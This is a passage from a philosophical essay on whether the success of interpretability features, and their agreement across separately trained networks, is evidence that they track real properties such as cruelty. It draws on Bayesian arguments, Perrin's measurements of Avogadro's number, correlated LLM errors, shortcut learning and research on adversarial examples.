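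Another population is all the concepts that researchers have probed for. Its success rate would be more useful, but researchers mostly probe for concepts they expect to find, so the rate may not hold for a different kind of concept. For example, success with longitude, sentiment and verb tense may be weak evidence about cruelty.

The third is the concepts in published studies, the only population that is easy to count. Selective reporting distorts it badly. Suppose researchers probe for 100 concepts, networks have features tracking 20 of them, and the likelihoods are again 0.9 and 0.1. The researchers find 18 genuine features and 8 spurious ones, so a reader who knows about all 100 attempts can calculate that 18 of the 26 successes, or 69 per cent, are genuine. If the researchers publish all 26 successes but only 14 of the 74 failures, the success rate appears to be 26/40, or 0.65, and a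 reader who applies the same formula gets a posterior of 0.95 instead of 0.69. If they publish no failures, the rate appears to be 1 and the formula gives a prior above 1, which is impossible. The likelihoods no longer apply, because every published result is a success, whether the feature is genuine or spurious.

Complete records of tested hypotheses are rare, but *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) provides one. An AI system proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about the internal geometry of a network trained on the activity of genes in single cells, and recorded every result. Some tests compared this network with a second one. About 40 hypotheses gave results in the expected direction. Roughly 27 passed their main control, which typically compared the result with shuffled data, and fewer than 15 passed the strictest controls.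 At least 15 hypotheses showed large effects that disappeared under strict controls. If Kendiukhov had reported only the 27, readers would have seen only successes.

We can apply Dawid and Hartmann's formula to these figures if we assume that a genuine structure passes the main control 90 per cent of the time. The success rate is 27/141, or 0.19. The probability that a successful hypothesis is correct is then 0.78 if spurious structures pass 5 per cent of the time, 0.54 if they pass 10 per cent of the time, and 0.26 if they pass 15 per cent of the time. About half of the 27 passed the strictest control, which fits the middle figure best, though that control may also have rejected some genuine structures. Even this record is not a random sample, because the system chose new hypotheses in the light of earlier results. The hypotheses also do not concern single features. But the calculation shows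 how much the conclusion depends on the false positive rate.

Researchers have an advantage over philosophers here because they can build networks that they know have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability (2025)* takes its title from a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Similarly, probes can recover information accurately from random representations, and sparse autoencoders find features that look meaningful in language models whose parameters are still random. The paper recommends also running every analysis on randomised copies of the network. The share of those copies in which a feature appears to succeed is an estimate of *b* that requires no view about realism.

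However, this estimate covers only one kind of error. Testing a randomised network measures how often the method finds a cruelty feature where the network has learned nothing. It doesn't measure how often the method mistakes a feature that responds to disapproving words for one that tracks cruelty, because only a trained network has such features. To measure that, researchers would need to test the method on features whose content they already know, such as ones they had trained to respond to disapproving words. Some useful features also fail when conditions change, and neither test would catch all of these.

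### Different priors about cruelty

For cruelty, the prior depends on whether we claim that the feature tracks people deliberately causing suffering or a moral fact about such acts. A moral realist and a moral sceptic, who denies that moral facts exist, can start with the same prior for the first claim, because both know that people deliberately hurt one another and that writers describe it.

The sceptic and the realist start far apart on the second claim, partly because they choose different reference classes. The sceptic may group cruelty with concepts such as *witch* or *unlucky star sign*, which writers used confidently, and often in agreement, although nothing corresponded to them. The realist may group it with *pain* and *poison*, which people learned about through experience. Magnus and Callender's dilemma applies in full here. Counting successful features cannot decide between these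 classes, because nobody can count the moral concepts that correspond to moral facts without first settling whether there are any.

Enough evidence can overcome a difference in priors. Suppose the realist starts at 0.5 and the sceptic at 0.01, and they find evidence that is nine times as probable if the feature tracks a moral fact as if it does not. The realist moves to 0.9, and the sceptic only to 0.08. After two more independent pieces of evidence of the same strength, the sceptic is at 0.88. Evidence can move any sceptic except one whose prior is exactly zero.

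The greater obstacle is that the present evidence is far weaker than this. A network can learn to reproduce people's verdicts whether or not those verdicts are correct, so the success of the cruelty feature is about equally probable on both views and barely changes the probability of either. This would be true even if the feature agreed with human judges 99 per cent of the time.

Evidence can move both the realist and the sceptic only if it is more probable on one view than on the other. Such evidence is not hard to find for the first claim. Researchers could give the network an account of a flogging whose writer approves of everything that happens. A feature that tracks suffering should be active on this text, while a feature that tracks disapproval should not. The realist and the sceptic would then revise their views in the same direction after seeing the result.

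For the second claim, the realist would have to predict a result that the sceptic considers unlikely. Researchers could, for example, train separate networks on the writings of societies that disagreed about a practice such as judicial torture. If the features merely record opinion, networks trained on approving writers should not class the practice with acts those writers condemned. If they did, the realist could argue that the networks had picked up something the writers missed. The sceptic could answer that the writers condemned similar treatment in other cases, and that the networks applied their own standard more consistently than the writers themselves did. The result might be three times as probable on the realist's view as on the sceptic's, which would raise the realist's probability for the claim from 0.5 to 0.75 and the sceptic's from 0.01 to about 0.03.

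## Whether agreement between networks is independent evidence

Networks that learn the same feature may not be independent pieces of evidence. If they were, and each was strong evidence, a dozen would outweigh almost any difference in priors, since a few strong, independent pieces of evidence can persuade even a sceptic. If they are not independent, counting each network as further evidence resembles Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that a report in it is true.

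### Many routes to one number

Agreement among methods has sometimes settled whether a thing exists, and the best-known case concerns atoms. If matter consists of molecules, then 18 grams of water, or the corresponding weight of any other substance, contains a definite number of them, called Avogadro's number. Jean Perrin estimated it by counting grains of resin suspended in water, which thin out with height as air does in the atmosphere. He and others also obtained it from phenomena that seemed unrelated to suspended grains. Perrin (1926), in *Jean Baptiste Perrin*, the text of his Nobel lecture, reports these values among others:

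| Phenomenon | Avogadro's number (× 10²²) |
|---|---|
| Thinning of grains with height | 68 |
| Jittering of grains (Brownian motion) | 64 |
| Rotation of grains | 65 |
| Blueness of the sky | 65 |
| Radiation from a hot black body | 64 |
| Electric charge on microscopic particles | 61 |
| Radioactivity | 62 to 70 |

In *Atoms*, published in French in 1913, Perrin listed thirteen determinations of Avogadro's number, all between 60 × 10²² and 75 × 10²². He wrote that their agreement gave the existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty". In the French text, quoted in the Académie des sciences' *Perrin hommage*, he called the agreement a miracle. Without molecules, there would be no reason to expect the calculations to agree, a point also made in *The Milky Way's Supermassive Black Hole* (2017), which discusses the case as a model for astronomers.

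Perrin saw that, because all thirteen equations contain Avogadro's number, a doubter could eliminate it and keep twelve equations about observable things. One could then use the yellow light from the mouth of a furnace to predict how fast tiny spheres spread through water, without mentioning molecules. Perrin replied that nobody could have found these equations without the idea of molecules, and that discarding it now would be like cutting a plant's roots. According to *Viscosity from Newton to Modern Non-equilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, he persuaded the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, but Ernst Mach and Pierre Duhem continued to reject atoms.

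In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt called a thing *robust* if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. He took robustness as a sign that the thing is real and not an artefact of one method, because methods that rest on different assumptions are unlikely to mislead in the same way. He also warned that robustness can be illusory. Several mathematical models in evolutionary biology had implied that selection between groups is weak, but in 1978 Michael Wade showed that they shared simplifying assumptions that favoured this result.

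Perrin's own work contains a smaller example. His most careful measurements of jittering grains gave 69, but he made them only six thousandths of a millimetre above the bottom of the preparation. His collaborator René Costantin then found that a nearby wall slows the grains, and measurements farther away gave 64. Repeating the original experiment at the same height would not have revealed this error.

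### A ceiling on the evidence

Suppose *n* separately trained networks all have a feature that seems to track some property. Call this result *E*, and let *T* be the claim that the feature really tracks the property. By Bayes's theorem, the odds of *T* given *E* are the prior odds of *T* multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, P(*E*|*T*)/P(*E*|not *T*).

If *T* is false, there are two ways in which all the networks could still have the feature. With probability *c*, a shared artefact, such as a habit of the writers whose text they all learned from, puts it into every network. Failing that, each network could acquire it by a separate accident, with probability *q*. So

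P(*E*|not *T*) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same. The likelihood ratio therefore can never exceed

P(*E*|*T*) / *c*

however many networks researchers add. The following numbers are only illustrative. They take P(*E*|*T*) as 0.9, *q* as 0.1 and the prior probability of *T* as 0.25, and compare networks that share no artefact with networks for which *c* is 0.2:

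| Networks | Ratio, *c* = 0 | Posterior | Ratio, *c* = 0.2 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.75 | 3.2 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 90 | 0.97 | 4.3 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 90,000 | above 0.999 | 4.5 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 9 × 10⁹⁹ | above 0.999 | 4.5 | 0.60 |

With the shared artefact, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 0.9/*c* = 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Prior odds of 1 to 3 therefore become at most 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.6, and the last 98 networks add less than 0.01 to that probability. Reducing *c* helps far more than adding networks. If *c* were 0.02, the limit would be 45 and the posterior could reach 0.94.

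Networks can share a great deal and still have a low *c*, because *c* is only the probability that what they share would produce the feature even if the feature did not track the property. Two networks that learned from the same encyclopedia have nearly everything in common, but if its entries on towns reflect where the towns are, the encyclopedia gives both networks information about longitude rather than producing an artefact.

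### Text, objective and architecture

Developers train language models on much of the same text. The GPT, Llama and PaLM models all learned from Common Crawl (a huge archive of web pages), Wikipedia and collections of books. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether such overlap makes networks alike. They trained pairs of small networks, including image classifiers and language models, on data sets that shared anywhere from none to all of their examples. With few exceptions, the similarity of the networks' representations, measured by CKA, rose with the overlap, even on kinds of data that neither network had seen.

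They then gave both networks in a pair identical images and changed only which attributes (shape, digit or colour) each had to report. The more attributes the two tasks had in common, the more alike the networks became. Overlap in data and task together had the strongest association with similarity. The networks were small and each pair had the same architecture, so the size of the effect in large models is unknown. The experiment also does not show whether the shared data misled the networks or informed them.

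Nearly all language models also have much the same *objective*, the quantity that training improves, because they first learn to predict the next token. The objectives of vision models vary more. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 collections of images. Some models had learned to assign human labels to pictures, some to match pictures with captions, and some to find structure in pictures without labels or captions. The researchers computed the CKA of every pair of models on each collection and tested whether the pairs that were most alike on one collection were also most alike on another.

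The correlation between collections averaged 0.76. Its consistency depended mainly on the models' objectives, and much less on their architecture or size. Models trained on captions were the most alike, whatever their architecture. However, only caption models had trained on the largest collections, so the effects of objective and data are hard to separate. On ImageNet, many pairs of models performed well with dissimilar representations. This counts against the idea that success at a broad task forces networks into a single representation.

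Most current language models are also transformers. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares three models in which each token draws only on earlier text with a fourth in which each token draws on text in both directions. The three were more similar to one another than to the fourth when measured by CKA, but neighbour overlap did not show this difference.

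For the 14 smaller of their 16 language models, Usama and Chang compared trained networks with untrained ones, whose parameters were still random. Training made the networks less alike on both measures. Average CKA between networks fell from 0.864 to 0.612, and neighbour overlap fell from 0.592 to 0.435. They conclude that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and shared patterns in text.

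The CKA scores are probably inflated, because the study used 800 problems and all of these models' vectors have more than 800 components, which raises the chance level that Gröger and colleagues identified. Neighbour overlap does not have this problem, and chance alone would give less than 0.01. Untrained networks probably agree because they apply similar arithmetic to the same words, so problems with similar wording get similar vectors. High similarity between two language models on the same text is therefore weak evidence that they learned the same things. This objection applies less to the longitude feature, because random parameters contain no information about where Lyon is.

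### Shared mistakes

Networks may agree on a correct answer because it is correct, but their agreement on a wrong answer must have another explanation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyses the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. For a second set of 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

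Suppose that in a fraction *s* of these joint failures something common to both models leads them to the same option, and that otherwise they choose at random among the wrong options. For the first set, 0.60 = *s* + (1 − *s*)/3, so *s* is 0.4. For the second it is about 0.34. These values don't estimate *c* for any particular feature, and they probably overstate what the models share through training, because question writers include tempting wrong options that would attract people too. Also, if the answer key is mistaken, good models will agree on an option marked wrong.

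In the second set, models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Mistaken answer keys might explain part of this, but it is still a problem for the view that growing agreement among better models is a sign that they are approaching the truth.

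The internal similarities that Usama and Chang measured raise the same difficulty, since the models were more alike on problems that most of them failed. Instruction tuning was not the cause, because the same was true of four raw models, whose CKA was 0.962 on problems that none solved and 0.827 on problems that all four solved. Usama and Chang suggest that on hard problems the models spread their attention more evenly over the text, which reduces the differences between them. They found this attention pattern in all six models they checked, but did not test whether it causes the similarity.

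Correlated errors can also contaminate the tests. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade the answers of others, and each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked mistakes they shared as correct. Researchers run a similar risk when they use one language model to write or label examples of cruelty and then look for a cruelty feature in another. Yu and colleagues reduced this risk by having human experts review their generated scenarios.

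### Later training and copying

Instruction tuning might make models more alike, because companies reward similar behaviour, but the evidence for this is thin. Wu and colleagues, whom Kim and colleagues cite, found in 2024 that a model's answers to a given task vary less than its training data, and less still after training on human feedback, but this concerns variety within one model, not agreement between models. Yu and colleagues found that Fairness was close to Authority and attributed this to training that rewards compliance, but the pattern must also occur in at least five of their seven raw models. Instruction tuning also shifted the moral directions differently in different model families, so it may even reduce agreement.

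Distillation, in which developers train one network to imitate another, threatens independence more directly. The smaller DINOv3 models, whose family broke the pattern in the study of galaxies, were trained this way. For language models, outsiders often do not know which models were trained to imitate others. On the questions that both got wrong, about 22 per cent of the total, Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer 99.87 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Two Llama models with a known relationship agreed 97 per cent of the time. We cannot tell from the answers alone why the models agreed, but it would be a mistake to count either pair as two independent networks.

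### Pictures, languages and brains

A defender of the argument can reply that none of this easily explains agreement between networks trained on different kinds of data. A photograph and its caption share no pixels or words, so an image network and a text network cannot agree about them merely by doing similar arithmetic on the same input. An artefact would have to arise in both kinds of network. If *c* is 0.2 for each kind and the two artefacts are independent, the probability of both is 0.04, which raises the ceiling from 4.5 to 22.5 and the posterior from 0.60 to 0.88. If the artefacts tend to occur together, with a joint probability of 0.15, the ceiling is only 6 and the posterior 0.67.

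The best evidence for the reply comes from an intervention. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives each word a vector that describes how a model's internal activity affects its output. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately turned one model's vectors into another's, even for words left out of the fitting. Rotating a word's vector from a text-only model into an image classifier trained without text raised the classifier's score for that object above almost all its other scores. The transfer also worked in the opposite direction.

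An accident of English prose could hardly produce this agreement. People chose which objects to photograph and which classes to put in ImageNet, so human interests may explain why both networks have a category for cars, but not why the pictures the classifier puts in that category contain cars. The reply is strong for visible objects, at least for broad categories. Koepke and colleagues found no such agreement in the finer detail.

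Agreement between languages is a weaker form of the same reply. Models represent a sentence and its translation similarly, and a model trained on a task in one language can often perform it in another. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) attributes this to languages sharing the higher-level rules that generate their content and differing in the lower-level rules that turn it into words. If so, agreement does not require identical text. But the shared rules might reflect how people organise their experience as much as how the world is organised.

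Networks can also be compared with brains, which nobody designed. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, review 25 studies that compare models' activity with brain scans of people reading, listening or watching. In 22 of them, researchers fitted a linear map from a model's activity to the scans and measured how well it predicted them. The predictions generally improve with the model's size and ability, which the reviewers take as support for the Platonic hypothesis.

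One of the studies, by Lin and colleagues, casts doubt on that trend. When they compared trained models with untrained ones whose vectors had the same length, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. But Merlin and Toneva found that some agreement remained in the brain's language regions after they controlled for individual words and for how well the model predicted the next one. The results for morality are less encouraging. Meek and colleagues trained models further on moral reasoning, or directly on brain scans, and neither method consistently brought the models closer to the brain data.

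Even a close match between networks and brains would not be independent evidence of moral facts, because the people scanned belong to the same species, and often the same culture, as the people who wrote the training text. If a cruelty feature records what people think of certain acts, it should resemble activity in the brains of people thinking about those acts.

### Human writing as the only route

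Perrin listed independent ways to measure Avogadro's number, and one could make a similar list for longitude. Networks could learn the positions of towns from prose, satellite photographs, airline timetables or sunrise records, and each source would have its own errors. Writers also have reason to get positions right, because mistakes can mislead travellers.

Cruelty is the worst case for the argument, because nearly all the evidence about it reaches networks through human writing. People write the training text, label the test cases and rate the answers during later training. Pictures help little, because they seldom show motives. When ten models agree about cruelty, they are less like ten of Perrin's methods than like ten measurements that share a source of error.

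Not all of this writing is opinion, however. A victim's account of a beating describes pain, fear and what the attacker did, and different victims have had different experiences. So *c* may be modest if the claim is that the feature tracks the deliberate infliction of suffering. Researchers could reduce it further by training networks on voice recordings or medical records.

If the claim is that the feature tracks a moral fact, the networks' shared training text includes the moral judgments in dispute. Suppose there is a probability *c* of 0.9 that writers' condemnation would put the feature into every network even if there were no such fact. The likelihood ratio is then at most 0.9/0.9, or 1, so a sceptic who gives the moral fact a probability of 0.01 should still give it 0.01 after a thousand networks have learned the feature. Training networks on the writings of different societies would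 lower *c* only to the extent that those societies formed their moral opinions separately, and they have traded with, conquered and converted one another for millennia. A network trained only on recordings of animals in pain would avoid human opinion, but it would have detected a moral fact only if facts about suffering are moral facts.

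## Useful features that stop working when conditions change

Agreement among networks proves less when they may share an artefact. So far, the probability of a shared artefact, *c*, has been hypothetical, but networks that classify images provide actual cases. Many of them succeed by using a feature that nobody intended, and separately trained networks often learn the same one.

### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions, such as those outside the laboratory. A *shortcut feature* is a feature that such a rule relies on. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did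 well on new pictures with the same layout. Many researchers would have reported this as a success, because the usual test uses unseen examples from the same source as the training data. But when Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes to other positions, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify the pictures by the position of the shapes rather than their appearance.

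A network that counted white pixels would also have passed the first test, because the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position or size. People expect a classifier to use shape because they already know what stars and moons are. A convolutional network could not have used the position shortcut, because it applies the same filters to every part of a picture. But a hundred networks of the original design would probably all have learned to detect position, and their agreement would have been no evidence that they recognised stars.

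Ordinary photographs contain shortcuts too. Some classifiers recognise cows on grassland but not on a beach, because grass predicted the label "cow" in their training data. Another classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, and could then rely on how common pneumonia was there. Geirhos and colleagues add that enlarging a data set does not by itself remove shortcuts, because cows do tend to stand on grass.

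But grass is a real property of the scene, and the cow classifier may detect it very accurately. People misnamed the feature. So a shortcut like this is compatible with the claim that successful features track something in the world, but it undermines any inference from a feature's success to the conclusion that it tracks the property researchers had in mind.

### Patterns that people cannot see

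*Adversarial examples* are a harder case for the no-miracles argument. They are pictures with changes too small for people to notice that make a network misclassify them. In a well-known example, a classifier labelled an imperceptibly altered picture of a panda a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. The same altered picture often fooled other networks too, and even produced the same wrong label, although researchers had at first taken such errors for quirks of individual networks.

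Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the alterations exploit patterns that really do predict the label. Suppose there are two classes, with *y* = 1 for one and *y* = −1 for the other, and let *f*(*x*) be the value of a feature for picture *x*, scaled to have an average of zero. The feature is *useful* if

average of *y* · *f*(*x*) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

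and *robustly useful* if this still holds, for some positive threshold, when an adversary may add to each picture whichever small change δ makes *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) lowest. A useful but *non-robust* feature predicts the label on ordinary pictures, but a change that people can't see can destroy or reverse the prediction.

To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues took an ordinary classifier and CIFAR-10, a training set of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they picked a class at random, adjusted the pixels slightly until the classifier assigned the picture to that class, and relabelled the picture to match. A photograph of a dog might now have the label "ship", although it would still look like a dog to anyone. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

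In a stricter version, they replaced each class with a fixed other class, so that all dogs might become ships. A network that learned from what people can see would then call real dogs ships and score close to zero. The accuracies on ordinary test photographs, including those from a reduced version of ImageNet, were as follows:

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
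| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Networks could therefore learn to classify new photographs fairly well from the invisible patterns alone, even when the visible content of the training pictures pointed to the wrong class. The patterns also recurred across architectures. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on pictures altered to fool a network called ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also, when trained normally, the ones most often fooled by ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

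These results come from image classifiers of 2019, and the percentages are weak evidence of how accurate or how easily fooled present systems are. But the results show that features can be predictive and recur across architectures while still being invisible to people.

### What later experiments added

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and obtained 62.0 and 33.4 per cent. They also distinguished two ways of fooling a network. For each classifier, they trained four copies that differed only in their random starting point, and measured how much an alteration changed the copies' average prediction. If the average barely changed, the alteration had exploited a weakness specific to one network, which they call an adversarial bug. About 40 per cent of the successful alterations were of this kind when each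 pixel could change by at most 3 of its 255 levels, but only 0.2 per cent were when it could change by up to 8.

They then made alterations designed not to change how the copies classified the pictures, and trained new networks on the altered pictures. With random labels, accuracy on ordinary photographs was 11.3 per cent, about the level of guessing. This gives the argument from convergence some support, because the alterations that worked on only one network carried almost no information about the pictures, while those that worked on several carried a good deal. Recurrence across networks did separate the quirks of a single network from patterns in the data, though only among networks with the same design and training method.

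Features that are useful under one training method can be much less useful under another. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) prepared one set of pictures containing mainly visible, robust features and another containing mainly invisible, non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set in four ways: to predict labels, to match two altered versions of the same picture, to fill in missing patches, and to remove noise. They then divided each network's accuracy by that of a network trained in the same way on ordinary pictures. For CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for the robust features and 0.31 for the non-robust ones. The non-robust features were useful mostly to networks that learned from labels, and Li and colleagues call them "paradigm-wise shortcuts". They had extracted these features from networks trained on labels, which may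 have favoured that method, but they had extracted the robust features from such networks too, and those worked well with the other methods.

Because language models share a training objective, agreement among them cannot rule out a shortcut tied to it, however many of them researchers compare.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, suggest where some of the recurring patterns come from. A network often represents more features than its vectors have entries, an arrangement known as *superposition*. Llama 3 8B, for instance, distinguishes more than 128,000 tokens using vectors of 4,096 entries. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular. If *a*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* and **v**ᵢ its direction, reading feature *j* off the hidden state gives

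*a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ(**v**ⱼ · **v**ᵢ), summed over all other features *i*

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary inputs because most of those features are inactive, but an attacker can activate unusual combinations that make it large.

Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks to compress several classes into fewer dimensions, starting each from different random values. When the classes occurred independently in the data, the networks arranged them differently, and an attack on one network worked on another only 5 per cent of the time. When classes occurred in pairs, 33 per cent of attacks transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98 per cent transferred. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Larger image classifiers showed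 similar effects. An attack that made a classifier label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the arrangement of the classes.

This interference recurs because the networks learned from the same real correlations. But the link between trucks and horses that an attacker exploits is a by-product of compression. Many networks share it even though it is not a property of trucks.

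It is uncertain how much of the vulnerability of practical systems superposition explains. Stevinson and colleagues show that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes experiments that changed superposition and vulnerability in both directions in toy networks, but the researchers had no way to control superposition in a realistic network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that studies of trained networks often rely on indirect measures of superposition, whose confounds nobody has tested.

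### Properties people miss, or artefacts

Non-robust features help networks predict successfully, and many networks learn them independently. A realist could therefore conclude that they track real properties that people miss. Another possible conclusion is that success and convergence are poor evidence of reality, at least for features. The choice between these conclusions depends partly on what counts as real.

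Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the debate has overlooked *artefacts*, which are neither noise nor straightforward features of the thing observed. A lens flare in a photograph helps predict the position and brightness of the light source, but the flare was not in the scene, and its shape depends as much on the lens as on the sun. In an example from Buckner's own life, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest on a cycling route reliably brought on a migraine aura, a jagged pattern that spreads across the field of vision. The aura was a reliable sign of being in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a property of the forest.

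Buckner leaves open that some non-robust features are not artefacts. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. Networks might similarly detect real patterns that human senses and concepts leave out. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on purpose. A film director may add a lens flare deliberately, and it misleads only a viewer who takes it for a weapon being fired.

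To tell the cases apart, Buckner proposes tracing each type of feature to its cause, looking for the feature with very different methods, and checking whether intervening on it has effects. Engineers have already traced one artefact, a checkerboard pattern in computer-generated pictures, to how far a filter moved at each step. Comparing methods works only if the researcher varies the design choice that produces the feature, and it may not be obvious which one that is. Li and colleagues' results are what one would expect if many non-robust features depended on learning from labels.

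A feature that changes when the world changes may still be an artefact, since moving the sun also moves a lens flare. Buckner's test works in the other direction, by changing the suspected artefact and checking whether the world changes too. Removing the flare doesn't move the sun, and migraine medicine doesn't change the forest. For cruelty, the test would be to change whatever in a situation activates the feature and see whether the victim's fear or injury also changes. If only the writer's adjectives change, the feature is tracking the description.

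*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) is more concerned with features that are genuine but unintelligible. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its questioners, and researchers often name shortcuts after it. Boge describes the opposite possibility. A network might outperform its users on a vast, poorly understood data set by using features that generalise well but for which people have no concept, and it could not explain how it succeeded. Boge's main example is AlphaFold 2, whose accurate predictions have not directly added to scientists' understanding of how a protein's sequence produces its shape.

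Boge credits networks only with *functional concept proxies*, not with concepts in the full sense. These are internal structures that give a network the abilities a concept would give a person, but they break down in some circumstances where a concept would not. A cruelty feature that works on most texts and fails on unusual ones fits this description. The notion also shows why the two Hans problems are hard to separate in practice. If a network flagged an act as cruel for reasons nobody could follow, its users could not easily tell whether it had detected real cruelty or made a mistake.

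A realist can still argue from a feature's success and its recurrence across networks that it carries information about some regularity in the data. Concluding that networks have discovered cruelty requires further evidence.

### Can anyone estimate the rate?

The probability that a successful feature is genuine depends directly on how often successful features are not what they seem. The published figures don't measure this rate. The 63.3 per cent that Ilyas and colleagues found is the accuracy that invisible patterns can support, and it does not depend on how many such patterns there are. The percentages from Crawford and colleagues count altered pictures, and they depend heavily on how large the alterations may be. The ratio of 0.31 from Li and colleagues compares two accuracies.

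For language models, the closest thing to a count comes from Liga and colleagues' study of moral verdicts, and it depends heavily on the comparison used. In one small Llama model, 442 of 512 attention heads had a significantly larger effect on moral phrases than on neutral ones, such as phrases about the weather. When the researchers compared moral phrases with phrases about prudence or manners, and corrected for the overall size of the effects, the number fell to 210. They expect differences like these between any two sets of phrases. Taken at face value, the first count would have suggested that most of the model's heads specialised in morality.

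In principle, researchers could estimate the failure rate directly by drawing a random sample of features that had passed the ordinary test, changing the conditions and counting the failures. If 6 of 20 features failed, the estimated rate would be 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 12 to 54 per cent. But this estimate would be a minimum, because researchers can only try the changes they think of. It would also miss stable artefacts. Cameras produce lens flares in every country, so a feature that relied on them would pass many changes of scene.

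A rate estimated from image benchmarks might be too high for language models. A pixel can change by an amount nobody notices, but replacing a word is usually visible. An image classifier with ten labels can use any pattern that separates those ten classes, whereas a model that predicts all kinds of text encounters cows on beaches as well as in barns. The non-robust patterns that Li and colleagues studied also did worst outside training on labels, and language models initially train mostly without labels. But the rate may be no lower, because superposition is at least as severe in language models. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a language model that seemed to reason but fell to chance once researchers removed superficial regularities from the test. It seems safest to treat the rate for language models as unknown.

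### Shortcuts that could pass for cruelty

Descriptions of cruelty differ from other texts in many ways, and a network could use any of them. Four candidates are negative emotion, taboo words, a tone of disapproval and bad outcomes of any kind. Testing them requires texts that have the suspected shortcut without cruelty, and others that have cruelty without the shortcut. These examples are invented:

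| Suspected shortcut | Shortcut without cruelty | Cruelty without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | A widow weeps at her husband's grave | Laughing boys spend a happy afternoon tormenting a cat |
| Taboo words | A cook swears with delight over a soup | "He held the kitten under the water and counted to sixty" |
| Tone of disapproval | A furious review of a hotel breakfast | A clerk's dry minutes of an interrogation under torture |
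| Bad outcome | A landslide buries a village | A man sets out to torture a dog, which escapes unhurt |

A feature that tracks cruelty should be active on the texts in the last column and inactive on those in the middle column. Suppose its average activation is 0.9 on texts with both cruelty and swearing, 0.6 on texts with swearing alone, 0.3 on texts with cruelty alone and 0 on texts with neither. A researcher who compared only the texts with both and the texts with neither would attribute the whole difference of 0.9 to cruelty, although two thirds of it comes from the swearing. The researcher should also remove the direction for swearing from the hidden states and check whether the feature still separates cruel acts from others.

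*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on emotion. It added a positive emotion such as pride or a negative one such as fear to the same moral situation and asked seven models to rate how acceptable the situation was. Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them, with larger shifts in smaller models. Human annotators showed no such systematic shift. Some emotions were exceptions. Remorse, for example, raised the ratings although it is a negative emotion, which suggests that the models were not responding to pleasantness alone. The experiment measured only the models' answers, so it does not show whether a particular internal feature responds to emotion.

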